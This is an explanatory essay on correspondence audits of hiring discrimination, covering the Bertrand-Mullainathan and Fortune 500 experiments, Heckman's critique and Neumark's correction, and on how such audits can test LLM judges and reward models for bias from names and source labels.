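# Correspondence audits as a test for bias in LLM judges and reward models

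## What is a correspondence audit, and why apply one to AI evaluators?

A correspondence audit is an experiment that tests for discrimination by sending decision-makers fictitious written applications. The researchers hold the qualifications fixed and randomly assign each application a cue to group membership, usually a name that most readers take to be Black or White, or male or female. They usually report a callback gap, which is the percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of applications that get a positive reply. British researchers were testing employers this way by 1970, and others have since done so in many countries.

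The decision-maker can also be a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models now read job applications and grade the output of other language models. A language model prompted to score, accept, compare or rank texts is called a judge. A reward model is a related system that only gives numerical scores to responses to prompts. Both are evaluators, and AI developers use their outputs to train further models. If an evaluator favoured certain names, universities or turns of phrase, it would give some wrong grades, and the preference could also pass into a system that many people use. A correspondence audit is an obvious way to look for such a preference because it requires no knowledge of how the evaluator works internally.

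### From actors to paper

Surveys cannot easily show whether employers discriminate. Two workers with the same schooling and years of experience in a survey may have looked different to the employer who interviewed them, so a gap in pay or employment between Black and White workers could come from discrimination or from something the survey left out. Correspondence audits avoid this problem by using invented applicants, which lets researchers control what employers see.

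In an in-person audit, researchers pair a Black and a White tester, match them on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, coach them for several days to interview alike, and send both to apply for the same job. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), list several problems with this method. Coaching cannot make two people identical. The testers know what the study is about, and since they do not actually want the job, they can let their beliefs affect how they interview. Testers are also expensive, so a study has only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can drive the result. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), supports the concern about testers' beliefs, recounting that in one prominent series of audits the trainers told testers about "the pervasive problem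 of discrimination in the United States".

A correspondence audit uses written applications instead of in-person testers. Because there is no interview, a tester's behavior can't affect the outcome, and large samples become affordable.

Researchers assign the names to the résumés at random. Otherwise, a researcher might unwittingly write stronger résumés for the White-named applicants and so create a gap in callbacks. With random assignment, the same résumé goes out sometimes as Emily Walsh's and sometimes as Lakisha Washington's, and over a large sample the two groups of applications end up alike in everything but the names. Any gap too large to be due to chance must then come from the names.

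The strictest form of correspondence audit uses matched pairs, each made up of two documents identical except for the cue under test. In field experiments, a recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice, so researchers also vary the layouts and work histories and rely on randomisation to even out these differences.

### Two field experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 help-wanted advertisements from Sunday newspapers in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They sent four résumés to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each a Black-sounding name. Employers replied by voicemail, to mailboxes the researchers had set up, or, rarely, by email.

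Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 9.65% received callbacks, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. That is a gap of 3.20 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks for résumés with White-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White-sounding name increased an applicant's chance of a callback as much as about eight extra years of experience would.

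Most of the advertisements contributed nothing to the gap in callbacks. Employers called nobody for 83% of them, and called equal numbers from each group for about another 5%. The gap comes from the remaining 12%, with employers favouring the White-sounding names in 8.4% of all advertisements and the Black-sounding names in 3.5%. An employer who rejects everyone may well have a preference that a count of callbacks cannot reveal. Callbacks also don't measure who gets the job or what it pays. And a name only hints at race, so some employers may have missed the signal.

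The second experiment was far larger. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms, nearly all of them Fortune 500 companies or their subsidiaries. They aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies at each firm, each in a different county, and to send eight applications to each vacancy. The applications went out in four pairs, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. The sampling ran in five waves from October 2019 to April 2021, according to their later paper on the same data, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

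The researchers recorded whether the employer tried to reach the applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of less than 0.2, in a regression that controls for region, wave and the other traits the researchers randomised. Employers contacted men and women at the same rate on average, but both the race and gender gaps varied considerably between firms.

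The gaps of 3.2 points in 2001 and 2.1 points in 2021 do not establish a trend, because the two studies approached different employers about different jobs. As a share of the Black contact rate, the gap was 50% in the earlier study and 9% in the later one. Much of that contrast arises because the large firms in the later study answered nearly three times the share of applications. In points, the later result is close to the gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 found in two other recent American experiments that Kline and colleagues cite.

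Some later papers give the 2022 gap as 1.6 points, but the average effect in the original article is 2.1, which is the number to use for the experiment as a whole. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), for example, describes 1.6 as the gap that remains within employers after an adjustment for employer and occupation. A figure of 0.016 does appear in the original article, in a table of separate regressions for White and Black applicants, but it is the difference between the two constants. It therefore measures the gap for one reference type of applicant, a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, club or pronouns. There is also little reason for an adjustment by employer to lower the average that much, because each vacancy received Black and White names in nearly equal numbers, which makes race almost unrelated to employer by design. When Kline and colleagues estimated the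 gap separately for each of the 103 firms that replied often enough, the average was 1.9 points.

### What a callback gap measures

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat equal applications unequally. Taste-based discrimination is a dislike of hiring from some group, which persists even when the employer believes that the applicants are equally productive. Statistical discrimination needs no dislike. The employer uses group membership as a guess about things that the résumé does not show, such as reliability or the quality of a school. Neumark shows how an audit adds the two together. For an outcome such as a wage offer, the measured difference between a Black and a White applicant with the same résumé is

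gap = γ + [E(X_B) − E(X_W)]

Here γ is the penalty that the employer attaches to a Black applicant of equal productivity, and E(X_B) and E(X_W) are what the employer expects of the unseen qualities of Black and White applicants. If the offer to the Black applicant is two dollars an hour lower, the whole difference could be γ, or the whole of it could be the term in brackets, and the experiment returns only the sum. (A callback is a yes or a no and not a wage, which opens the door to a further objection, that a gap can appear merely because employers think one group more variable than the other.)

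Bertrand and Mullainathan sent stronger and weaker résumés to the same employers and found a wider racial gap in callbacks among the stronger ones. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate for White-sounding names from 8.50% to 10.79%. For Black-sounding names the rate went from 6.19% to 6.70%, a rise small enough to be chance. Statistical discrimination doesn't easily explain this, because a fuller résumé leaves employers less to guess, so one might expect the gap to narrow. But pure taste-based discrimination doesn't easily explain other parts of the data, such as how little the gap differed between occupations. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the existing theories explained their findings poorly.

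The US Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from basing decisions on an applicant's perceived race, whether the motive is distaste or a guess about productivity. This is called disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a rule takes no account of race or sex but still disadvantages one group more than others. Kline and colleagues give an example of each from lawsuits that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought in 2019. In the disparate treatment case, a chain of shops told a male applicant that it did not consider men for sales jobs. In the disparate impact case, a trucking company made all applicants take a physical test that, the commission alleged, disproportionately excluded women.

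A correspondence audit can detect whether an evaluator reacts to a cue about group membership, such as gender, but not whether a rule it applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. Suppose an employer rejects every résumé with a six-month employment gap, and such gaps are more common among women. The audit assigns the gaps at random, in equal numbers to men and women, so the rule lowers both groups' callback rates equally and the audit finds no difference. A clean result therefore shows only that the employer doesn't react to the cue. The same limit applies when the evaluator is software.

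### Judges, reward models and preference data

No formula defines a good answer, so developers have nothing obvious to train a language model on if they want it to give good answers. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to define quality, so developers collect preference data, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. Paid annotators can supply these records, but an LLM judge can do so faster and for less money.

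A reward model turns the records into scores. The standard recipe borrows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.1, the difference is 0.4 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

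Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the developer has two answers that are identical except that A credits the advice to a famous teaching hospital and B credits it to a small-town clinic. A judge picks A. The record added to the preference data contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice.

The reward model is then trained on the judge's labels. Suppose it starts by giving both answers the same score, so the formula gives the recorded choice a 50% probability. Training makes that choice more probable, which it can only do by raising r(A) relative to r(B). One label among many thousands changes the scores very little. But if the judge picks the famous hospital in 60% of such comparisons, the scores that best fit the labels give the hospital's name a bonus of 0.4, the same difference as in the example above.

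In the last step, the policy, which is the language model being trained to get high scores, writes several answers to a new prompt. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely in future. Answers that mention a famous hospital now score 0.4 higher for the same advice, so the policy can raise its scores by naming such hospitals more often, perhaps even when the advice has no particular source. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy on the preference data, in which case the label affects the policy directly.

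This example is hypothetical. Other labels may shift scores in the opposite direction, and a bonus of 0.4 may be too small to matter beside differences in content. Still, the example shows why it makes sense to test the evaluator. Bias is simple to measure in the judge's choices, but much harder to trace in the behaviour of a policy trained on them.

### What changes when the subject is a model

Employers remember earlier applications, so Kline and colleagues had to leave a day or two between successive pairs to avoid suspicion, and they made sure that no two applicants to the same firm shared a name, email address or phone number. A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next unless the auditor or the surrounding software supplies it, which makes true matched pairs possible. Gao and colleagues gave each model the same job posting and candidate profile twice, with identical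 education, work history, age and gender and only the name changed, and asked for a one-word verdict on whether to call the candidate back. They also turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so that only the name could alter the answer.

An auditor can see a model's decisions on both members of a matched pair, which no field experiment allows. When an employer calls Emily, the experimenter can't learn whether the same employer would have called Lakisha that same morning with the same résumé, and so has to compare averages. The auditor of a model can also find and read each discordant pair, meaning a matched pair whose two members received different decisions.

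Models are also inexpensive to question. Gao and colleagues put 24,024 pairs to each of fourteen models to compare Black and White names, for a total of more than 670,000 verdicts. The Fortune 500 experiment collected about an eighth as many over a year and a half, with a break for the pandemic. Low cost also matters because audits need to be repeated. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue that companies retrain and replace their matching software so often that a hand-made audit is soon out of date. They therefore have language models write the test résumés as well. This creates a risk that studies using paper résumés hardly faced. A language model that rewrites a résumé to suggest an older or a disabled applicant may also make the applicant sound slightly less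 able, and the audit would then count a difference in qualifications as bias. They try to prevent this by generating a neutral base résumé first and adding the cue in a separate step.

The other practical advantage is that a model can return a score. An employer either calls or doesn't, and in Boston and Chicago most applications got no call, so they revealed little about the effect of the name. A judge can rate a candidate from 0 to 100, and a reward model produces a number for everything it reads, so in principle even a hopeless application can show whether the name made a difference. In practice, the scale may be less fine than it looks. *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of language models that read résumés with the identifying fields removed, found that most models shortlisted every candidate, so their shortlists could not show a gap. The scores were so close together that any effect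 of ethnic background common to the minority groups was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The paper interprets this to mean that these measures lack the resolution to detect a small effect. That seems right, because a number that small could mean either that the models treat candidates fairly or that they barely use the scale.

Auditing models instead of employers removes the problems of nervous testers, suspicious recruiters and small samples, and most of the problem of missing replies. The problems of interpretation largely remain. A name still signals more than race. The auditor still chooses the base documents, meaning the résumés or answers into which the cues are inserted, and a gap found on one set may not appear on another. Auditing models also raises a new question about realism. The employers in the field experiments were making actual decisions and did not know that anyone was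 watching, whereas a model's response to a researcher's one-word prompt may or may not resemble its work inside a company's hiring software. And however many pairs an auditor tests on one model, the results apply only to that model, as if the auditor had sent 24,024 pairs of applications to a single employer rather than surveyed a labour market.

The distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination also applies to AI evaluators, in an altered form. It would be odd to say that a reward model dislikes anyone, but we can ask whether a cue moves the score because it went along with better answers in the training data, or for no such reason. The answer hardly matters for race in hiring, where the law prohibits both kinds of discrimination, but it matters a great deal for many of the cues that an evaluator meets. A reader who trusts a medical journal over an anonymous post is using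 evidence, and a judge that does the same may be working as intended. Calling a score gap between two source labels bias therefore requires an argument that the label should have made no difference, and random assignment cannot provide that argument.

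## Can a gap appear without discrimination?

In 1993, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that the yes-or-no nature of callbacks undermines the usual reading of a callback gap. An employer who dislikes neither group and expects the same average quality from both may still call one group more often because the employer believes its members vary more in quality. Heckman developed the argument in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) and concluded that audits can find discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists. According to Neumark, researchers went on running audits for almost two decades without answering this argument.

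### A bar and two spreads

Suppose that an employer calls an applicant whenever

visible quality + unseen quality > bar

Visible quality is what the résumé shows, and the auditor sets it at the same level for everyone. Unseen quality is everything else that matters, such as reliability, and the employer has to guess it. The employer believes unseen quality follows a bell curve with a mean of zero in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.25 in group B.

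If the résumé falls one unit below the bar, the applicant needs unseen quality above 1. That is one standard deviation above average in group A, and 15.9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. In group B it is only 1/1.25 = 0.8 standard deviations, and 21.2% lies beyond. The same calculation at other levels of visible quality gives these callback rates:

| Visible quality, relative to the bar | Group A | Group B | B minus A, in points |
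|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 5.5% | +3.2 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 21.2% | +5.3 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| +1 | 84.1% | 78.8% | −5.3 |
| +2 | 97.7% | 94.5% | −3.2 |

An applicant with a weak résumé needs unusually good unseen qualities to meet the employer's standard, and more people in group B have them. An applicant with a strong résumé falls short only if those qualities are unusually bad, which is also more common in group B. Two audits of the same employer could therefore find opposite biases because one team wrote better résumés.

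Heckman complained that audits rarely report how qualified their invented applicants are. Reporting this would only partly help, since a résumé is weak or strong relative to a hiring standard that researchers can't see. Neumark adds that researchers have reasons to avoid both extremes, because weak applicants get too few callbacks to analyse and very strong ones may look overqualified.

The same mechanism can hide real discrimination. In one of Heckman's examples, an employer holds Black applicants to a bar 0.25 higher. If the employer here does the same to group B, and the résumés are one unit below the original bar, a group B applicant needs unseen quality above 1.25. That is one standard deviation for group B, so the employer calls 15.9% of group B applicants, the same rate as for group A. The audit finds no gap, although everyone in group B faces a higher bar.

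Heckman made this argument about in-person audits in Chicago, Washington and Denver. In Chicago, the Black and White testers got the same result in 86% of 197 attempts. Only the White tester got the job in 9.6%, and only the Black tester in 4.5%. In Denver the Black testers did slightly better. He wrote that "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in such numbers. This seems too strong, because in most cases of equal treatment the employer hired neither tester. In Washington, exactly one tester got the job in 60 attempts, and 46 times it was the White tester. But his point about unequal spread doesn't depend on how one counts these cases.

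### The same penalty at different callback rates

Even when the two groups have equal spread, the same penalty produces a different gap depending on how many applicants the employer calls, whether the gap is measured in points or as a percentage. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1 and the employer marks group B down by 0.2, résumés exactly at the bar get callback rates of 50.0% for group A and 42.1% for group B, a gap of 7.9 points. The gap falls to 4.4 points one unit below the bar and 0.9 points two units below it. Over the same range, the percentage gap grows, with group A getting 19% more callbacks than group B at the bar, 38% more one unit below it and 64% more two units below it.

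Converting callback rates into standard deviations, assuming equal spread, gives a more stable comparison between the Boston and Chicago experiment and the Fortune 500 one. The penalty is about 0.22 standard deviations in the first and 0.07 in the second, a ratio of roughly three.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to send résumés of varying quality. Let x be visible quality, β the value that the employer puts on it, c the bar, γ the penalty on group B (a negative number if there is one), and σ the spread of group B relative to group A. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

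P(callback, group A) = Φ(βx − c)

P(callback, group B) = Φ((βx + γ − c) / σ)

If all the résumés are equally good, the audit yields only two callback rates, and many combinations of the penalty γ and the spread σ fit them. Adding résumés of a second quality level yields two more rates, which is enough to estimate γ and σ separately.

Return to the employer whose discrimination was invisible, and add résumés half a unit below the original bar. The employer calls 15.9% of the weaker and 30.9% of the stronger applicants in group A, and 15.9% and 27.4% in group B. The calculation then has three steps:

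1. Convert the rates into distances from the bar, in standard deviations. Group A's are −1.0 and −0.5, and group B's are −1.0 and −0.6.
2. Compare the effect of the better résumé. It moved group A by 0.5 and group B by 0.4. If the employer values the improvement equally in both groups, group B's standard deviation must be 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as large.
3. Put group B on group A's scale by multiplying its distances by 1.25. They become −1.25 and −0.75, each 0.25 below group A's. That is the hidden penalty.

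Neumark fits all the résumés at once with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread differ between groups. He applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, where the ordinary estimate is a gap of 3.0 points after controlling for the résumés' other contents. The corrected penalty was larger, between 5.4 and 8.6 points depending on the controls and the sample. The estimated spread was 1.15 to 1.37 times as wide for Black-sounding names, which would have helped applicants with those names and weak résumés, and so masked some of the discrimination.

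These estimates are imprecise, however. The standard error rises from less than 1 point to about 4, and none of the spread ratios differs significantly from 1. The method also needs quality differences that change employers' decisions, but better résumés barely raised callbacks for Black-sounding names in that experiment. Applying the three steps to just the four callback rates for weaker and stronger résumés gives group B a spread more than three times as wide, which is not credible. Neumark got more plausible figures by using many separate résumé features.

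The second step makes the key assumption that employers value visible quality equally in both groups, which they may not. For instance, an employer might discount a Black applicant's degree, and the smaller response would then look like wider spread. Neumark proposes a partial test. If spread alone explains the smaller response, it should shrink the effects of experience, honours and language skills by the same proportion. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data pass this test. But data from employers who discounted everything on a Black applicant's résumé by a fifth would also pass, and the correction would wrongly attribute the discount to spread.

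Neumark also simulated employers who break the assumption. The method still found no discrimination when there was none, and when there was some, it exaggerated the amount but got the direction right. He warns, however, that the result is less clear-cut when the bar is not at the average of unseen quality.

### Ten studies re-examined

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to every suitable study of race, ethnicity or sexual orientation that they could find. Of more than 80 field experiments since 2000, only ten had varied the applicants' quality in a usable way. Six concerned jobs and four concerned rented housing. The job studies gave thirteen estimates, shown here in percentage points with standard errors in brackets:

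| Country and group | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate | Relative spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Turkish names, callback | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Belgium, Turkish names, immediate interview | −5.6 (2.6) | +7.3 (8.7) | 0.55 |
| Sweden, Middle Eastern names | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Cyprus, gay men | −41.0 (1.0) | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Cyprus, lesbians | −41.1 (1.1) | −49.9 (1.6) | 2.27 |
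| Malaysia, Malay against Chinese | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Canada, Chinese | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Canada, Indian | −5.6 (0.7) | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| Canada, Chinese surname with English first name | −6.3 (0.8) | −2.9 (5.4) | 0.84 |
| Canada, Pakistani | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Canada, Greek | −3.5 (1.7) | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| Canada, British | −3.1 (1.1) | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
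| United States, Black-sounding names | −3.0 (0.6) | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

All thirteen uncorrected estimates show significant discrimination. After the correction, six still do, including the American one, which is significant only by a looser standard. Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence on hiring discrimination is less robust than it looks.

The seven estimates that drop out don't show that employers were fair, though. The Pakistani and Greek estimates didn't shrink, and lost significance only because their standard errors grew about ninefold and twelvefold. Four estimates changed sign, but only the Malaysian reversal is significant, and it requires employers to think that Malay graduates vary about a ninth as much as Chinese graduates. The statistical model probably fits those data badly.

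The housing studies, from Sweden, Spain and the United States, held up much better. All seven of their estimates remained significant, with corrected gaps of 7.4 to 18.2 points. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mainly about ability to pay, which a short message can convey, while employers care about much that an application leaves out. Response rates may be another reason. Unequal spread has little effect when the response rate is near one half, and the table of callback rates shows that landlords replied favourably to about half of the majority-group enquiries in three of the four studies.

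Whether unequal spread counts as discrimination depends partly on the definition. Neumark treats the gap it produces as an artefact, because the gap depends on which résumés the researchers happened to send, and he knows of no legal writing that counts a belief about variance as discriminatory. But the American regulations that Neumark and Rich quote require employers to judge people as individuals and not by "characteristics generally attributed to the group", and unpredictability sounds like one of those. Under either definition, the raw gap correctly describes how the name affected decisions on those résumés, but it shouldn't be read as a fixed penalty that would apply to other résumés.

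### Does the problem carry over to models?

The arithmetic applies to a language model even if it has no beliefs about unseen quality. Neumark points out that employers' decisions also need some source of random variation. If all employers saw the same application and reasoned the same way, they would call everyone or no one. In an audit of a model, the variation comes from anything that affects the verdict other than the cue and the listed qualifications, such as the job posting, the wording of the résumé or randomness in the model's output. If these affect verdicts more for one group than for the other, a yes-or-no audit has Heckman's problem.

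Some audits of language models vary quality as well as the name. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) both add or remove up to three qualifications. Neither applies Neumark's correction, and no published audit of a language model seems to. The concern about unequal spread in models is therefore still theoretical.

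There is evidence that models give yes-or-no verdicts as if they were applying a score threshold. Roy and colleagues asked four models for both a verdict and a score from 0 to 100, then looked for the score that best separated each model's acceptances from its rejections. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The fit was very good for Nemotron but only moderate for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered this to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones to the basic résumé raised it to 81.2, yet the model shortlisted all three versions every time. A name that lowered the score by ten points would probably not have changed any verdict on the basic résumé.

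It is risky to compare callback gaps between models, such as the fourteen that Gao and colleagues tested. A model that accepts nearly everyone can show a smaller gap than a stricter model with the same underlying penalty. Auditors should at least report each model's overall acceptance rate beside the gap.

In a forced choice, the rival document serves as the bar. When a judge compares one document from each group, unequal spread doesn't create a gap, at least if the variation is symmetric. Two equally good candidates each win half the time however much their groups vary, and a candidate who is better by a given amount wins equally often from either group. Unequal spread does create a gap when a judge picks the best of a larger set, because the more variable group has more candidates at the extremes. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of many answers is making this kind of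 choice.

Raw scores have no cutoff, so unequal spread around the same average doesn't change the average difference in scores. The same is true of other open-ended amounts, such as the salary estimates in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). But a judge's scores may rise less with quality for one group than for the other. Suppose each unit of quality adds ten points for group A and eight for group B, and both groups score 50 at average quality. Two units above average, group A scores 70 and group B scores 66. Two units below, group A scores 30 and group B scores 34. An audit with only strong base documents would find a bias against group B, one with only weak documents would find a bias against group A, and one with average documents would find no bias.

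Roy and colleagues give an example of what this could look like. GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 85 on the same full résumé, but at 55 and 78 respectively with two qualifications removed. The example shows that two names can tie on one version of a résumé and differ by 23 points on another. It is not evidence of bias against a group, because they picked it out afterwards, other cases went the other way, and they found no significant effect of surname group overall.

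With scores, an auditor can measure the two slopes directly instead of assuming they are equal. This works only if the scores are not bunched at either end of the scale. If a judge gives nearly every answer nine or ten out of ten, the upper limit may hide a penalty on the best answers, and the lower limit can hide differences in the same way. Coarse scales also bring back the bar, since a grade from 1 to 5 amounts to four bars in a row. A developer who keeps only the answers that score above a cutoff brings it back too.

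Auditors of models can deal with much of this more easily than Neumark could. They can test every cue at many levels of quality and plot the two curves without assuming a bell curve. They may also be able to avoid choosing the quality level themselves. Neumark and Rich note that the bias would disappear if the invented applicants were as varied as the real ones. Field researchers seldom know what an employer's other applications look like, but developers who audit their own judge have the answers it actually grades and can use a random sample of them as base documents.

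## What does a name tell the evaluator besides race or gender?

An audit's result depends on the names, however well the auditor chooses the base documents. Random assignment lets the auditor attribute a gap to the names, but not to a particular property of them. Besides race and gender, a name hints at a person's age, religion, country of birth and family background. Gertrude sounds older than Madison, and Mohammed suggests a religion as well as an ancestry. If an employer rejects Lakisha Washington because the name makes them think of a poor school, the audit counts that as a reaction to race.

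In statistical terms, the name is an instrument for perceived race. It isolates the effect of perceived race only if it influences the outcome in no other way, and names rarely meet that condition.

### Names, race and class

Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used records of more than 16 million births in California from 1961 to 2000 to measure how closely first names track race. They gave each name a score from 0 to 100:

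score = 100 × P(name | Black) / [P(name | Black) + P(name | White)]

A name four times as common among Black children as among White children scores 80. The average score for Black children rose from 60.9 in 1961–67 to 71.0 in 1989–2000. Some names are given almost exclusively to children of one race. Of 405 children named DeShawn, 403 were Black, compared with 6 of the 2,328 named Molly.

Until the late 1970s, distinctively Black names revealed little about a Black family's income or education. By the 1980s and 1990s, they had become more common among mothers who were young, poor, unmarried and less educated. But all the family and neighbourhood characteristics that Fryer and Levitt could measure in this later period explained only about 9% of the variation in how distinctively Black the names were. A name is therefore a poor guide to any one family's circumstances, though an employer might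 still rely on it.

If employers penalized the name itself, Black people with distinctive names should fare worse than otherwise similar Black people without them. In the published version of their paper (2004), Fryer and Levitt found no such pattern after controlling for circumstances at birth. They reconcile this with the audits by suggesting that discriminatory employers use the name to learn an applicant's race, which they would otherwise learn at the interview. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their study. But birth records only show who has a name, and Crabtree and colleagues (2022) point out that people often misperceive economic reality, so researchers have to ask readers what they infer from a name.

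Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans on an online work platform which race they associated with various names. Nearly all the Black names were ones given mostly by Black mothers in New York. Respondents identified them as Black 75.0% of the time when they saw only the first name, 82.5% when it came with a typically Black surname, and 66.5% with a typically White one. These rates may be higher than in real hiring, because the survey asked about race and a recruiter skimming résumés may not be thinking about it.

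Whether respondents recognised a name as Black depended heavily on class. About 92% of New York children named DaQuan have Black mothers, and the share is about the same for Jabari. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% for Jabari. Respondents recognised 91.8% of the Black names in the quarter with the least educated mothers and 59.5% of those in the quarter with the most educated.

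This makes it hard to separate class from race by comparing names. Suppose that employers ignore class, lower the callback rate by 4 points for anyone they believe is Black, and never mistake a White-named applicant for a Black one. The gap will be 3.7 points for Black names given by the least educated mothers and 2.4 points for those given by the most educated, because employers recognise the second group as Black less often. An auditor could easily mistake this difference for a class effect. Using only the best-recognised names doesn't solve the problem, since those names tend to have the strongest link to class.

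Gaddis found 89 audits since 1970 that used names to signal race, but only 17.5% had tested how people perceived the names. Another 37.5% reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from one other popular list. Researchers have had better lists since 2023. *Validated Names for Experimental Studies on Race and Ethnicity*, by Charles Crabtree and colleagues, covers 600 names that about 4,000 Americans rated for education, income and citizenship as well as race. Elizabeth Elder and Matthew Hayes also published a tested list that year. With such ratings, an auditor can choose Black and White names that suggest similar incomes.

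The same surname can send a different racial signal on a résumé with a different address. About 53% of Americans named Jackson are Black and 42% are White, but *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) shows that the probability that someone with a given surname is Black or White also depends on who lives nearby.

### Can an experiment vary race at all?

Researchers can't assign an applicant's race as they would a treatment in an experiment. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), James Greiner and Donald Rubin avoid this problem by defining the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of race. The treatment begins when an employer first sees a cue to race, such as a name, so researchers can hold fixed anything settled earlier, such as the applicant's degree. This makes a correspondence audit a legitimate experiment on perceptions,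 but it doesn't remove the class problem, because the employer may infer both race and class from the name at the same moment.

In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow question whether class is a confound. They treat race as a bundle of attributes, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood, religion and social status, only some of which researchers can vary. On this view, an audit measures the response to one or two of these attributes, and researchers should state which ones.

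Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a more fundamental objection in a 2019 law review article. She argues that race is a social category, made up of the history and status that a society attaches to a group, so it can't be isolated by holding everything else equal. In her view, an experiment that tries to vary race alone reduces it to its outward signs. She also argues that calling something discrimination involves a moral judgement, which no experiment can supply. Suppose an employer gives less credit for a degree from a historically Black college. Before running an audit, researchers have to decide whether to hold the college fixed as a qualification or count the lower credit as part of treating Black applicants worse.

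A defender of audits can accept much of this. An audit doesn't need to isolate race to show that an employer would have called the same applicant under a different name, and the law can condemn that without settling what race is. This reply seems good when only the name changes, but it gets weaker as researchers add clubs, languages and personal descriptions, because they must decide whether each addition counts as a qualification.

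### Names as strings of text

Unlike human readers, language models process text in chunks called tokens. A common name such as Nancy may be a single token, while a rarer name such as Nichelle may be several. Distinctively Black names tend to be rarer in the training text, so race, frequency and token count are correlated. Haozhe An and Rachel Rudinger tried to separate their effects in *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) by swapping names in questions about everyday social situations. Both a name's demographic associations and its token count affected the models' answers.

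Those models were far weaker than today's, and newer ones may handle split names better. An auditor can test this by comparing scores for names from the same group that differ in token count. If two equally recognisable Black women's names get different scores, race can't easily explain the difference. The auditor has to recount the tokens for each model family, because developers split text in different ways.

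It is less clear whether the auditor should adjust for a name's rarity. Fryer and Levitt found that nearly 30% of Black girls born in California had a first name unique among babies born there that year, compared with about 5% of White girls. If a model gives lower scores to rare names, adjusting for rarity could make the measured racial gap disappear while Black applicants still got lower scores. In the legal terms introduced earlier, scoring rare names lower would look more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

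A model may also link a name to a famous person. Names like Serena and Kanye have associations that have little to do with the average member of any group. A full name can match a real person's by accident, so auditors should check full names as well as first names.

### Does the model read the cue as intended?

An auditor can check what the model infers from a name by showing it the same documents and asking it to guess each person's group. The auditor should do this in separate requests, because the question could change a later verdict. The auditor should also ask about class, age and country of birth, and test the name both alone and in the full document.

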